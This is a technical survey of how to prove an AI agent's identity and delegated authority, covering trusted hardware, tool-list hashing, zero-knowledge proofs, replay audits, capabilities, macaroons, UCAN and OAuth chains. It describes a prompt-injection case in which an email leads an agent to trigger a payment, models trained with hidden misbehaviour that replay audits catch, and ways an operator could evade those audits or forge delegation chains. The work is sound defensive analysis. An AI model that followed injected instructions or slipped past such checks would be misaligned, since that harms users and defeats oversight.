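Ordinary protected virtual machines protect the main memory but not the graphics processor, where a language model usually runs. They also measure one large image without separating the parts that come from different suppliers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to fix both problems. It uses AMD processors together with NVIDIA H100 graphics processors that have their own protection. Omega hashes the agent's code, the model and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and combines the hashes into one signed identity, which changes if the operator swaps the model.

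Giving each agent its own protected machine is slow. Bodea and colleagues put the start-up time at about 18 seconds, and one server can hold only about 500 such machines. Omega therefore runs many agents inside one protected machine and re-measures only the parts that change. Each agent then depends on Omega's software to keep the other agents out.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) combines hardware with SPIFFE. It ties the measurement to each action's token, so another process on the same machine can't reuse a token meant for the protected software.

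Omega does not defend against physical attacks or side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after the check. Two machines that load the same files produce the same measurement, so each copy of the software still needs its own key.

For most agents today, the larger gap is in proving which model is running. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, notes that most companies that sell access to language models over the internet don't offer this kind of hardware report. Skyway's operator could therefore prove which program sends requests to the model, but couldn't prove which model answers them.

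### Hashes of prompts and tools

An agent can also change by gaining a tool. In Zhou's example, an agent has a certificate for writing and testing code, then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program files and key don't change, so its credentials remain valid.

Zhou's remedy, from March 2026, is to put a hash of the whole tool list in the agent's certificate:

$$H_{\text{cert}} = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(\mathrm{canonical}\{(\mathit{id}_i, \mathit{version}_i, h_i, P_i)\}\big)$$

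Here $h_i$ is the hash of tool $i$'s code and $P_i$ is the list of its permissions. "Canonical" means the software sorts and encodes the list in a fixed way, so the same tools always give the same bytes. The certificate also names the model. At each request, the checking software hashes the current tool list and refuses access unless the result equals $H_{\text{cert}}$. If Skyway adds a payment tool, its certificate stops working and it needs a new one from an authorised person or organisation. Conversations and memories don't affect the hash.

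The check adds very little time to a tool call. On a laptop-class chip, hashing a list of 10 tools took 5 microseconds, and hashing a list of 100 took 52. Verifying the certificates took 97 microseconds. With logging included, the total was about 0.6 milliseconds, whereas a typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Nguyen and Husain report that their own set of checks adds about 174 microseconds per request.

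The hash is reliable only if the report of what is running is accurate. An attacker who controls the agent's software could submit the old tool list while using a new one, unless a separate gateway handles every tool call. Closed-source tools are harder to verify, because Zhou can hash only their name, version and published interface, and the supplier can change the underlying code without changing any of these. Nguyen and Husain's perfect results also call for caution, because their checks ran in the same process as the simulated agents, with no signed report from hardware. The checks identified a tool by its module and function name, so an attacker who changed the code inside the function would presumably have passed them.

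In Nguyen and Husain's design, the operator approves the agent's configuration, and its own certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt into the agent's identity token. This protects against an intruder who changes the agent without the operator's knowledge. But an operator who wants to move to a cheaper model can approve it and issue a new token. A booking service that kept the old token could tell that something had changed, but not whether Skyway had become worse at its job.

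Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, hash much less. Their identity digest covers the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and the upper limit of its authority. It leaves out weights, memory, skills and tool versions, because an agent that learns would otherwise lose its identity at the first update. If the digest is the same in June as in March, a service can conclude that Skyway's limits are the same, but Skyway's model may have changed. Qin and colleagues' digest is easier to use if a service only needs to check what Skyway is allowed to do, while Zhou's approach suits a service that has tested a particular version of Skyway and needs to detect changes to it.

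### Proving which program ran

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system meant to stop someone who steals an agent's private key from passing off a different program as that agent. BAID includes a hash-like commitment to the program, $C_P$, in the agent's identifier and requires the agent to prove that this program ran.

BAID does this with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof along with the result. A service checks the proof by computing

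$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, C_P, x, y, \pi) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

where $vk$ is a public verification key, $x$ the public input, $y$ the output and $\pi$ the proof. The service doesn't have to run the program again, and it learns nothing about the private inputs. A thief with Skyway's key and another program could not produce a proof that passes for Skyway's $C_P$.

A session begins with a proof that the owner's face matches a stored template, followed by a proof that the agent's configuration matches a hash on a blockchain. Each later exchange with the language model gets its own proof, which includes a check of the previous proof, so nobody can drop or reorder an exchange without breaking the chain.

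Lin and colleagues tested BAID on a machine with an Apple M1 chip. Each stage of the program ran in 9 to 19 milliseconds, but each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce. A session with three exchanges needed about 162 seconds of proving. Checking took 14 milliseconds for the first proof, rising to 93 for the last. Checking would therefore barely delay the booking service, but Skyway would need more than half a minute of proving for every exchange.

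BAID does not bind the model. Its program calls a language model over the internet and proves that the reply came from the provider's server over a genuine encrypted connection. We still have to trust the provider about which weights produced the reply. Zhou describes BAID as proving the model's entire computation, at about 120 seconds per proof, but this doesn't match the design or the timings that Lin and colleagues report. Zhou also correctly objects that an agent can gain tools through MCP without any change to its program or to $C_P$.

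The face check's proof shows that two lists of numbers, one from the camera and one from the template, are similar enough. Both lists are private inputs, so someone who controls the machine and has a copy of the template could apparently enter it for both and get a perfect match.

### Weights that come from the key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties the key to the model directly, by computing the model's weights from the private key:

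$$W = \mathrm{HKDF}(sk, \mathit{tag})$$

HKDF is a standard function that expands a short secret into as many random-looking bytes as needed, and the tag is a fixed label. At registration, the agent proves that its public key and the hash of its weights both come from the same private key, without revealing that key. A program on the Solana blockchain stores the hash. For every later step, the agent must supply a signature and a proof that it computed the step with weights matching this hash.

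The signature alone would keep out a stranger, but the operator holds the key, so the check on the weights is needed to catch a swapped model. When Suzuki tried such a swap, the blockchain program rejected it. The agent also ran for 2.36 days on a test network without a rejected step, and each proof was about 1.5 kilobytes.

This is the tightest binding of the five, but it works on a very small scale. Suzuki's network has 416 random, untrained weights. A language model has billions, and they come from its training data, so no one can derive them from a key. An operator could instead publish a hash of the trained weights. Otsuka and colleagues describe a design that puts such a hash in the agent's DID document, so that a changed model no longer matches its identity. Someone must still check that the running weights match the published hash, which is the problem trusted hardware is meant to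 solve.

Suzuki's scheme also doesn't address copying. The private key is stored unencrypted on one machine, and anyone who steals it can also derive the weights from it. In Suzuki's tests, two copies with the same key showed no difference in behaviour. The paper accepts the risk of key theft and offers no way to recover from it.

### The same program can give different answers

Otsuka and colleagues object that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee how it will act, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. They are right, and better hashing or hardware won't change that. But premise 3 is only about which software ran. If the booking service has tested a version of Skyway and found that it holds the wrong seats once in 500 trips, a binding to that version gives the service a reason to expect about the same rate on similar trips. Without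 the binding, the test results might be about some other program. Even with it, the service can't infer whether this particular hold is wrong.

The objection is more serious for replay, a way to check for a swapped model when the provider offers no hardware report. An auditor runs the declared model again on a recorded input and compares the new output with the original. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, with deliberate randomness set to zero. The score was the share of positions at which two outputs had the same character. For two runs of the same model, it averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. For outputs from different models, it averaged 0.114.

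This measure is strict, because one extra word near the start shifts every character after it. The best cut-off for telling "same model" from "different model" was 0.146, and Kimi's average was barely above it, so an honest operator that uses Kimi would fail many of these checks. Zhou therefore suggests combining several measures of similarity.

Replay did better at detecting secretly altered models. Zhou trained hidden misbehaviour into three small open models and tested replay in 357 set-ups, using 10 to 200 prompts. Replay caught at least 90% of the substitutions in every set-up. That is encouraging, but the catch rate doesn't measure how often replay would wrongly flag an honest operator.

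Passing many checks puts a limit on how different a substitute can be. If its output fails the comparison on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, it passes $n$ independent checks with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An auditor who wants 99% confidence sets this equal to 0.01, which gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For 200 checks, $\varepsilon$ is about 2.3%. A substitute could therefore differ from the genuine model on about 2,300 of 100,000 requests without giving the auditor good grounds to suspect it. The calculation also assumes that the checked prompts are typical of real use and that the operator can't recognise a check and send it to the genuine model.

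Replay also needs an accurate record of the input. Zhou has the sender sign a hash of each message, so that the receiving agent can't later claim it received a different one. If Atlas sends Skyway instructions, an auditor can replay Skyway and confirm that it did what its declared model would do with them. But if nobody can verify which model Atlas ran, the auditor still won't know whether the genuine Atlas would have sent those instructions.

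## Tokens that carry authority

Premise 4 is that Skyway's authority came from someone entitled to give it, and that nobody expanded it along the way. The booking service can't tell whether Skyway may hold two seats for this user just from knowing which key signed the request, or even which software uses that key. It can keep a list of who may do what and look up the caller, or it can require a capability, which is a reference to a resource combined with permission to act on it. A cloakroom ticket is a capability because it identifies one coat and entitles its holder to collect it.

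The table below lists some permissions from the Paris trip, including those of Haven, the hotel agent.

| | Flight seats | Hotel rooms | User's calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | search, hold | search, hold | read |
| Skyway | search, hold | none | read |
| Haven | none | search, hold | none |

The column for flight seats is an access control list, which the booking service would store and check whenever somebody asked for a seat. Skyway's row is a list of capabilities, which Skyway would hold itself.

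*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two systems differ in how permissions change and in which side has to know about the other. The table leaves out both differences, and because its rows and columns contain the same facts, many people have taken the systems to be equivalent. An access control list names agents, so whoever edits it has to keep up with every agent that appears or disappears. If Atlas starts a helper for ten seconds, someone with the right to edit the booking service's list must add the helper and later remove it. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body for digital identity, concludes that this doesn't scale to agents. With capabilities, Atlas can pass the helper what it needs, but the booking service may then no longer have a complete column showing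 who can hold a seat.

The word "capability" dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for an operating system. As Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* describes it, each running program had a list of capabilities, and each entry named an object, such as a segment of memory, and the permitted kinds of access. The program referred to an object by its position in the list. A program could start a subordinate program with an empty list and copy capabilities into that list, but only ones it held itself. The operating system maintained the lists, so programs couldn't invent entries. No single operating system controls Atlas, Skyway and an airline's booking service, so a token needs cryptography to stop anyone inventing one.

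### The confused deputy

The standard argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy describes it in *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article, and calls the story "nearly true". Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write any file in that directory.

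The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition. Let $\mathrm{Priv}(X)$ be the set of pairs $(o, r)$ such that $X$ may perform action $r$ on object $o$. A deputy $D$ is confused if a request from a user $U$ causes $D$ to perform $r$ on $o$ although

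$$(o, r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U) \quad\text{and}\quad (o, r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D)$$

At Tymshare, $o$ was BILL and $r$ was writing. More careful authentication would have made no difference, because the operating system had already correctly identified the calling program.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. That would have protected BILL, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

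Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves if they recognise the person in front of them.

In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it to write statistics. To get debugging output, the user must pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability for BILL can't direct the output there, and the compiler never needs to check a name. Because a capability both identifies the file and grants permission to write to it, an attacker can't name a file and rely on the deputy's permission to write to it.

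Agents with broad logins have the same problem as the Tymshare compiler. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an office agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work, so it answers. If the agent could query the database only with a capability that came with the request, the request would fail.

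### Deputies that capabilities don't protect

Hardy's remedy works only if each capability covers one resource. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out that a single grant for many resources brings the fault back, because the holder must again name the resource separately from the permission. If Skyway has one token for all of its operator's bookings, a traveller can give Skyway a stranger's booking reference and ask it to cancel that booking. To prevent this, Skyway would have to make itself a narrower token that covers only this traveller's booking, and use that one.

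A program can also hold several narrow capabilities and use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues warn against trying each capability until one works. Signed tokens make this mistake easier than operating-system capabilities do, because a token contains the resource's name as readable text, and somebody can send Skyway the name without the token. Skyway's software then has to find a token that fits, and it may pick one that it received for another purpose. Miller and colleagues think such a system can still be safe if each token arrives with the request it is for and the recipient keeps track of which token belongs to which request. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) similarly argues that capabilities deal with the fault in a single call, but that a program working through a long task may hold unrelated authorities at the same time.

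Keeping track is the difficult part for an AI agent because, as Surapani and colleagues observe, it reads instructions, documents and emails in one context, and a probabilistic component chooses its next action. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment tool makes the payment because it receives a valid credential.

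Even a perfectly chosen token leaves some harm possible. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tests tokens that limit an agent's purpose, data, operations and destinations. These tokens block attempts to send data to a forbidden destination or to gain extra authority. But the paper also proves that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent a leak to a destination that is permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, if Skyway may attach a note to a booking and an attacker can read the note, a token check won't stop Skyway from including the user's passport number.

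*Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) reports an older proof by Rajani, Garg and Rezk that capabilities can't prevent every attack, and concludes that a capability system can't be fully secure. This is compatible with Hardy's argument, which requires only that capabilities remove the fault in which a user names something they have no right to touch.

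### Skyway's token, field by field

The token that Atlas gives Skyway might look like this:

```
token:
  issuer:      Atlas's public key
  holder_key:  Skyway's public key
  resource:    booking.example/flights
  actions:     search, hold
  conditions:  passengers = 2, price <= 1500 USD
  expires:     today, 18:00
  parent:      hash of the user's token for Atlas

signature:     Sign(Atlas's private key, H(token))
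```

The issuer is whoever grants the authority. A valid signature shows that Atlas's key made the grant, but Atlas doesn't own any seats or any of the user's money, so the booking service also needs a reason to accept grants from Atlas. It finds that reason by following the parent field back to the user's own grant. UCAN, ZCAP-LD and Biscuit are token formats built for such chains of grants. To verify the user's grant, the service must already know the user's key, so Subramanian and Sengupta expect services such as banks to register each user's public key in advance. For payments, the company behind the agent could instead pay from its own account and charge the user later, but this gives the user less control over what the agent spends.

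The holder's key identifies the party that may use the token. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design*, put a hash of the key in this field, which does the same job in less space. Their design is for organisations such as hospitals that run computations on one another's data, and its tokens contain entries of the form

$$\tau = (r, a, s, c)$$

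where $r$ is the resource, $a$ the action, $s$ the scope (for example, one particular medical study) and $c$ a list of further limits. The service compares a request with the entries and refuses it unless at least one covers it.

The capability itself is the combination of the resource and the actions listed in Skyway's token. The token lets Skyway hold seats but not buy them, so a request to pay for them fails whatever Skyway's reasons. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes this token and issues one for buying, with a more precise amount.

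The conditions narrow the grant further. The service can check "two passengers" and "at most $1,500" by comparing the token with the request. A limit on total spending is harder to check, because ten separate holds at $1,400 each would all pass. Skyway's token has no record of earlier holds, so the service has to keep count. Fenoglio and Treleaven likewise limit their tokens to conditions that a service can check from the request, the token and the clock. The service uses its own records to enforce any rule that depends on earlier events.

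A token's expiry time limits how long a mistake or theft can do damage. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest lifetimes of around five minutes as one option, after which the agent must fetch a new token. This adds some delay, but it gives the issuer a regular chance to refuse.

### What a thief can do with a token

Suppose an attacker finds Skyway's token in a log file at 17:30. If it is a bearer token, nothing ties it to its holder, so the attacker can use it from any machine to hold seats for two at up to $1,500 until 18:00, and the requests will look just like Skyway's. The damage is still much smaller than if an API key for the operator's whole account had leaked, because the token has narrow conditions and expires soon.

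If the booking service requires proof of possession, a copy of the token is useless without Skyway's private key. DPoP is one standard for making such a proof with each request. An attacker who steals both the token and the key can use the token as if it were a bearer token. An attacker who controls Skyway doesn't need to steal either, because Skyway's wallet will still sign the proof. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft and the manipulation of a legitimate agent as separate threats, and key-binding addresses only token theft.

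The holder's key in the token offers protection only if the service checks it. Subramanian and Sengupta call their tokens "bearer tokens" and let each resource decide whether to ask for proof that the presenter controls the named identity. A service that skips this step treats a key-bound token as a bearer token, and the agent cannot tell.

The check also lets a service conclude more about who sent a request. A valid bearer token shows that the request falls within a grant somebody made, but the sender could be anyone who has seen the token, including staff who read the logs. Bucci and colleagues compare this to a nightclub that admits people by secret code. If a member lends the code to a friend, the club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't shut the friend out without changing the code for both of them. With a key-bound token, the possible senders are limited to those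 who could sign with Skyway's key or cause something to be signed with it.

### Macaroons

Macaroons, bearer tokens from Google, let each holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) build them from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

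The booking service picks a secret root key $k$ and an identifier $id$ for the new macaroon, and computes

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, id)$$

Each restriction, or caveat, then uses the previous code as its key:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, \mathit{caveat}_i)$$

A macaroon contains only the identifier, the list of caveats and the last code. Suppose the user receives $(id, s_0)$ from the booking service, adds the caveat "action = hold" and gives Atlas the resulting macaroon, whose code is $s_1$. Atlas then adds "price ≤ $1,500" and gives Skyway the new macaroon, whose code is $s_2$.

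Skyway can add a third caveat, such as "before 18:00", because it has $s_2$ and can compute $s_3$ from it. To remove the price limit, Skyway would need $s_1$, the code for a macaroon with only the first caveat. It can't compute $s_1$ from $s_2$, because that would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. It can't build $s_1$ from the beginning either, because it doesn't have $k$ or $s_0$. Adding "price ≤ $5,000" doesn't help, since the service requires every caveat to be true and the limit of $1,500 is still there. This attenuation relies on Atlas keeping $s_1$ to itself, because anyone who obtains the wider macaroon can use it.

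When the macaroon comes back, the booking service recomputes the whole chain from the root key $k$ and compares the result with the code it received. Verification therefore requires $k$, and anyone who has $k$ can produce a valid macaroon with any caveats, or none. If the booking service gave $k$ to a partner airline so that the airline could check macaroons too, the airline could also forge them.

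This matters a great deal to an investigator, though hardly at all to the booking service, which has no reason to deceive itself about its own seats. If the user denies having authorised a hold, a valid macaroon in the service's records doesn't prove otherwise, because the service could have made it afterwards. The chain also doesn't show who added which caveat. A token signed with the user's private key is better evidence, because the service can check it with the public key but couldn't have produced it.

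Birgisson and colleagues accept this weakness for the sake of speed. On their server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds. With RSA, a common public-key scheme, signing took 458 microseconds, checking a signature took 27, and generating a key pair took 54,000.

A service can also tie a macaroon to a key by adding a caveat that requires a message signed with a particular private key. The macaroon is then no longer a pure bearer token. Other caveats can require a fresh statement from a third party, for example that the user is still logged in with an identity provider.

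### Whether to ask who is calling

Classical capability systems don't check the caller's identity. Hardy's repaired compiler, for example, relies on the file capability the user supplies, regardless of who the user is. This helps authorization, because a deputy that never consults identities can't be misled by them. But it leaves a gap in attribution, because a bare capability shows that its holder may act without identifying the holder. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) credits Horton, a later system from the same tradition, with raising the question of who authorised an action.

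The Decentralized Identity Foundation wants to add identity to capabilities. Its draft acknowledges that traditional capability systems leave identity out on purpose, but argues that agents need it because so many parties could be liable. It calls bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of an agent system, mainly because anyone who steals one can use it, and tokens tend to turn up in logs and in agents' context windows. The Foundation also recommends keeping the signing keys in a separate component that the agent can't access.

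The last point slightly weakens the case for keys. A component that can keep a private key away from the model can also keep a bearer token away from it, so leaks through the context window aren't a reason to prefer keys. The better reason is that a bearer token must be sent to each service that accepts it, which leaves a working copy with the service and in any log that records the whole request. A private key isn't sent, and its signatures are of little use to a thief if the service accepts only fresh ones.

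Bucci and colleagues, writing for the same foundation, recommend a type of bearer token, a random string that the server looks up in a table, for systems where one server handles many thousands of requests per second. In one implementation, a decision took one lookup for the request and one for each delegation behind it. Certificates tied to keys are slower to check, especially in long chains, but an agent can pass them on while offline, and they carry their own history.

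The speed advantage matters less for an agent than it once did for a web server. Birgisson and colleagues measured RSA on a processor that was already old in 2014, and a signature still took less than half a millisecond. That is a tiny part of a typical tool call, so Skyway's user would never notice the difference when Skyway holds a seat. Speed matters more for a public fare search that answers thousands of queries a second, and a thief who stole a token for it could only look up fares. A bearer token seems reasonable for that search, but a poor choice for anything that spends money.

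The larger burden of key-bound tokens is that the operator must protect and replace a key for every copy of Skyway it wants to tell apart. These tokens can also reduce privacy, because a service that sees the same key on every request can link the requests. The Decentralized Identity Foundation proposes using a fresh key for each grant and keeping a separate record of who is behind it, where an auditor can find it. The booking service would then know that whoever has this key is allowed to hold these seats, but would need the separate record to learn that it was Skyway.

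## Passing authority from agent to agent

Premise 4 also requires that the user was entitled to give Atlas the authority, and that the token Atlas signed for Skyway grants no more than Atlas received.

### Delegation and impersonation

Atlas can pass authority to Skyway through impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, Atlas hands over its own token or key, so Skyway's requests look exactly like Atlas's. In delegation, Atlas signs a new grant that names Skyway's key. The booking service can then attribute Skyway's requests to Skyway, and Atlas can cancel Skyway's grant without affecting any other agent.

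Impersonation is common because it takes no preparation. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), the Decentralized Identity Foundation's comparison of authorization formats, gives the example of a user who pastes an access token into an agent's prompt. The service then logs everything the agent does under the user's name, and the user can't revoke the agent's access without losing their own. South recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. The UCAN specification, which defines a token format by Zelenka, Holmgren and colleagues, describes the aim as "sharing authority without sharing keys."

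### What "no wider" means

Attenuation requires a way to compare two tokens. Suppose a token allows a set of actions $A$ on a set of resources $R$, expires at time $t$, has a budget $b$, and permits $d$ further delegations. A child token $T'$ is no wider than its parent $T$ if

$$T' \le T \iff A' \subseteq A,\; R' \subseteq R,\; t' \le t,\; b' \le b,\; d' \le d$$

A design that counts delegations also makes each one use up a step, so that $d' \le d - 1$.

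"No wider than" is a partial order, so some pairs of tokens can't be ranked. A token for searching with a limit of $3,000 is neither wider nor narrower than a token for holding seats with a limit of $1,000. The order is useful because it is transitive. If Skyway's token is no wider than Atlas's, and Atlas's is no wider than the user's grant, then Skyway's is no wider than the user's grant. A service can therefore check a long chain one link at a time.

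Comparing budgets and times is usually easy, but Subramanian and Sengupta note in a footnote that whether a token is narrower depends on the domain. Someone has to decide whether permission to buy a seat includes permission to hold it. Even a budget of €1,400 can't be compared with one of $1,500 without an exchange rate. Formats settle some of these questions with fixed rules. In UCAN, the command `/crud` covers `/crud/read` but not `/stack/pop`.

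Adding a condition to a token can increase the authority it grants. Every caveat added to a macaroon narrows it, but in an early version of UCAN, a list of caveats is a list of alternatives, and a request has to meet only one. Zelenka and colleagues give the example of a permission to update a blog if the post is a draft, or if the post is published and today is Monday. Adding a third entry would widen the permission. A programmer who assumed that more conditions always mean less authority would write a check that accepts the wider token.

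### Checking the trip link by link

With invented expiry times and delegation limits, the two tokens in Subramanian and Sengupta's trip example look like this:

| | User's token for Atlas | Atlas's token for Skyway |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with | The user's key | Atlas's key |
| Holder | Atlas's key | Skyway's key |
| Actions | Search and hold | Search and hold |
| Resources | Flights, hotels, restaurants, local transport | Flights |
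| Budget | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Expires | 20:00 | 18:00 |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

Skyway sends both tokens with its signed request to hold two seats for $1,400. The booking service then works back to the user:

1. It verifies the request's signature with the key that Atlas's token names as the holder.
2. It checks that the request fits that token. The request is for a hold on flights, costs less than $1,500 and arrives before 18:00.
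3. It verifies the signature on Atlas's token and confirms that the user's token names the same Atlas key as its holder.
4. It compares the two tokens and confirms that Atlas's grant is no wider than the user's in any row.
5. It verifies the signature on the user's token with the user's public key, which the user registered in advance.

Step 4 matters because Atlas can sign anything. If Atlas gave Skyway a budget of $6,000, every signature would still verify, and only the comparison would reveal the problem.

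Step 5 is just as important. Skyway could generate a new key pair, call it the user's, and use it to sign a $5,000 grant to a second key that it calls Atlas's. This forged chain would pass the first four steps but fail the fifth, because the service has no record of the key at its root. Even a signature from a party the service trusts isn't always enough. Zagidulin and Caballero warn that general-purpose credential software may not distinguish a statement that an agent works for Acme from a statement that it may transfer funds. The service needs a grant from someone who controls the account.

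The check reduces the user's privacy. Subramanian and Sengupta want to reveal as little as possible about the user's plans to each service, but a chain reveals the permissions at every link. It would therefore reveal to the airline's booking service that a customer looking at $1,400 seats has $5,000 to spend. A fresh key for each grant would hide who the parties are but leave the budget visible.

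### Three valid budgets that exceed the total

Suppose Atlas gives Skyway, Haven and the local transport agent each a token to spend $2,500. Each token is narrower than the user's $5,000 grant, so every chain passes all five steps, but together the three agents can spend $7,500.

The order compares each child only with its parent, so $b_i \le b$ for every child $i$ does not imply $\sum_i b_i \le b$. Further delegation widens the gap between the total allowed and the user's grant. If each of the three agents starts three helpers with $2,500 each, the nine helpers' tokens alone allow $22,500, though each token is still narrower than that grant.

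Atlas could avoid this by dividing the money so that the parts add up to $5,000. The booking service can't verify that Atlas did so, because it receives only the chain that leads to Skyway. Dividing the money also means that if the flights cost $1,200, Haven can't use the other $300 of Skyway's budget until Atlas issues new tokens.

Enforcing the total requires a shared counter that every purchase goes through, for example at the user's bank. The counter must check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. Suppose $2,000 is left and two agents try to spend $1,500 each at once. If the counter checks the balance for both purchases before deducting either, both go through and the user is $1,000 over budget. Services also have to contact the counter before each sale, so they can no longer approve a purchase just by checking the chain themselves. South's suggestion to limit a credential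 to a fixed number of operations also requires a shared count if several services accept that credential.

Subramanian and Sengupta's two rounds of permission reduce the danger, because the first tokens can't be used to buy anything. If the user's second grant, which allows buying, listed each price separately, a service could compare Atlas's token with the price the user approved. The service would still have to make sure that nobody used the same token twice.

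### How five formats build a chain

The link-by-link check assumes that Atlas can write a new token itself. In some systems it has to ask a server.

| Format | How the chain grows | Who can extend it | Works offline? | Where narrowing is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCAN | A new token refers to earlier ones by hash | The holder | Yes | At the service, which compares each token with its parent |
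| ZCAP-LD | A new token travels with the earlier ones | The holder | Yes | At the service, in the same way |
| Biscuit | A new block goes on the end of the same token | The holder | Yes | At the service, which applies the conditions in every block |
| OAuth token exchange | A server issues a new token with a longer list of actors | The authorization server | No | At the authorization server |
| AAuth | A server issues a new grant and logs it | The user's Person Server | No | At the parent agent for sub-agents; not required for chained calls |

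With UCAN and ZCAP-LD, Atlas can start a helper and give it authority without a network connection, because it needs only its own private key and the helper's public key. A ZCAP-LD request must include the delegated part of the token chain in full, so the service doesn't have to fetch it. A UCAN can instead refer to its parent tokens by hash, and the service finds them in a local store or over the network. Versions of UCAN that link by hash avoid Prakash's objection that UCANs grow quadratically with the length of the chain because each contains the earlier ones.

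With offline delegation, Atlas also may not know who holds authority derived from its own. Zelenka and colleagues warn that a recipient can delegate further without alerting whoever gave it the authority. The booking service receives a delegation chain only when somebody uses it.

Biscuit narrows authority by adding conditions, as macaroons do. But it uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a Biscuit without being able to forge one. The service evaluates all the blocks together, so a later block can't cancel an earlier restriction.

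In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the comparison earlier. A registry issues the child's credential only after a protected component, which holds the agents' keys, has checked that the child's capabilities are a subset of the parent's, that the chain isn't too long, and that the child won't outlive the parent. This catches mistakes before anyone acts on them, but a service that relies on it has to trust the component and the registry. Zagidulin and Caballero treat an early check as a convenience for whoever delegates, and leave the decision to the service's own verifier.

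OAuth, the standard behind most requests to let an app use an online account, has a central authorization server that issues tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another. Atlas can ask the server for a narrower token for Skyway, and the server can record the parties in an "act" field, short for "actor":

```
sub: the user
act: Skyway
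    act: Atlas
```

The outer entry identifies the agent acting now, and the nested entry identifies the agent that acted before it. A server in the middle makes policy easier to manage, as South points out, but adds a delay at every step.

The nested list is weaker evidence than a chain of signed grants. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that earlier actors "remain informational only" under the standard, which doesn't define how to validate the path between them. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes an attack that exploits this. The entries aren't individually signed, so someone with two genuine tokens could combine steps from both into a chain that never happened. The server normally signs the finished token, so an outsider can't just edit the list. The danger seems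 greatest when a server copies in steps it didn't handle itself, such as those in another organisation's token. Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to record the path, some of which let a service verify it.

### Whether every link has to be narrower

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes a draft protocol for agents. The user chooses a Person Server, which represents the user, handles consent and logs each "mission", the task the agents are working on. If Atlas starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's requests go through Atlas, which can refuse or narrow them. In a chained call, however, Skyway gets its own grant from the Person Server, which may be wider than Atlas's.

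Hardt deliberately omits the subset rule for chained calls. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, the draft's reason is that the Person Server evaluates each step against the mission, which is "more flexible than algebraic attenuation rules."

In the trip example, Skyway needs the traveller's passport number to book a flight, but Atlas does not. If all of Skyway's authority had to come through Atlas, the user would first have to give Atlas access to the number. A coordinator would end up with every permission its helpers might need, which is bad for security. With AAuth, the Person Server can give the number to Skyway alone.

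Supporters of the subset rule can reasonably reply that it limits what Atlas can pass on, but the user can still give Skyway a second token directly. UCAN defines how to combine authority from several tokens. AAuth adds convenience, because the Person Server can issue the extra grant without Atlas having to hold the permission.

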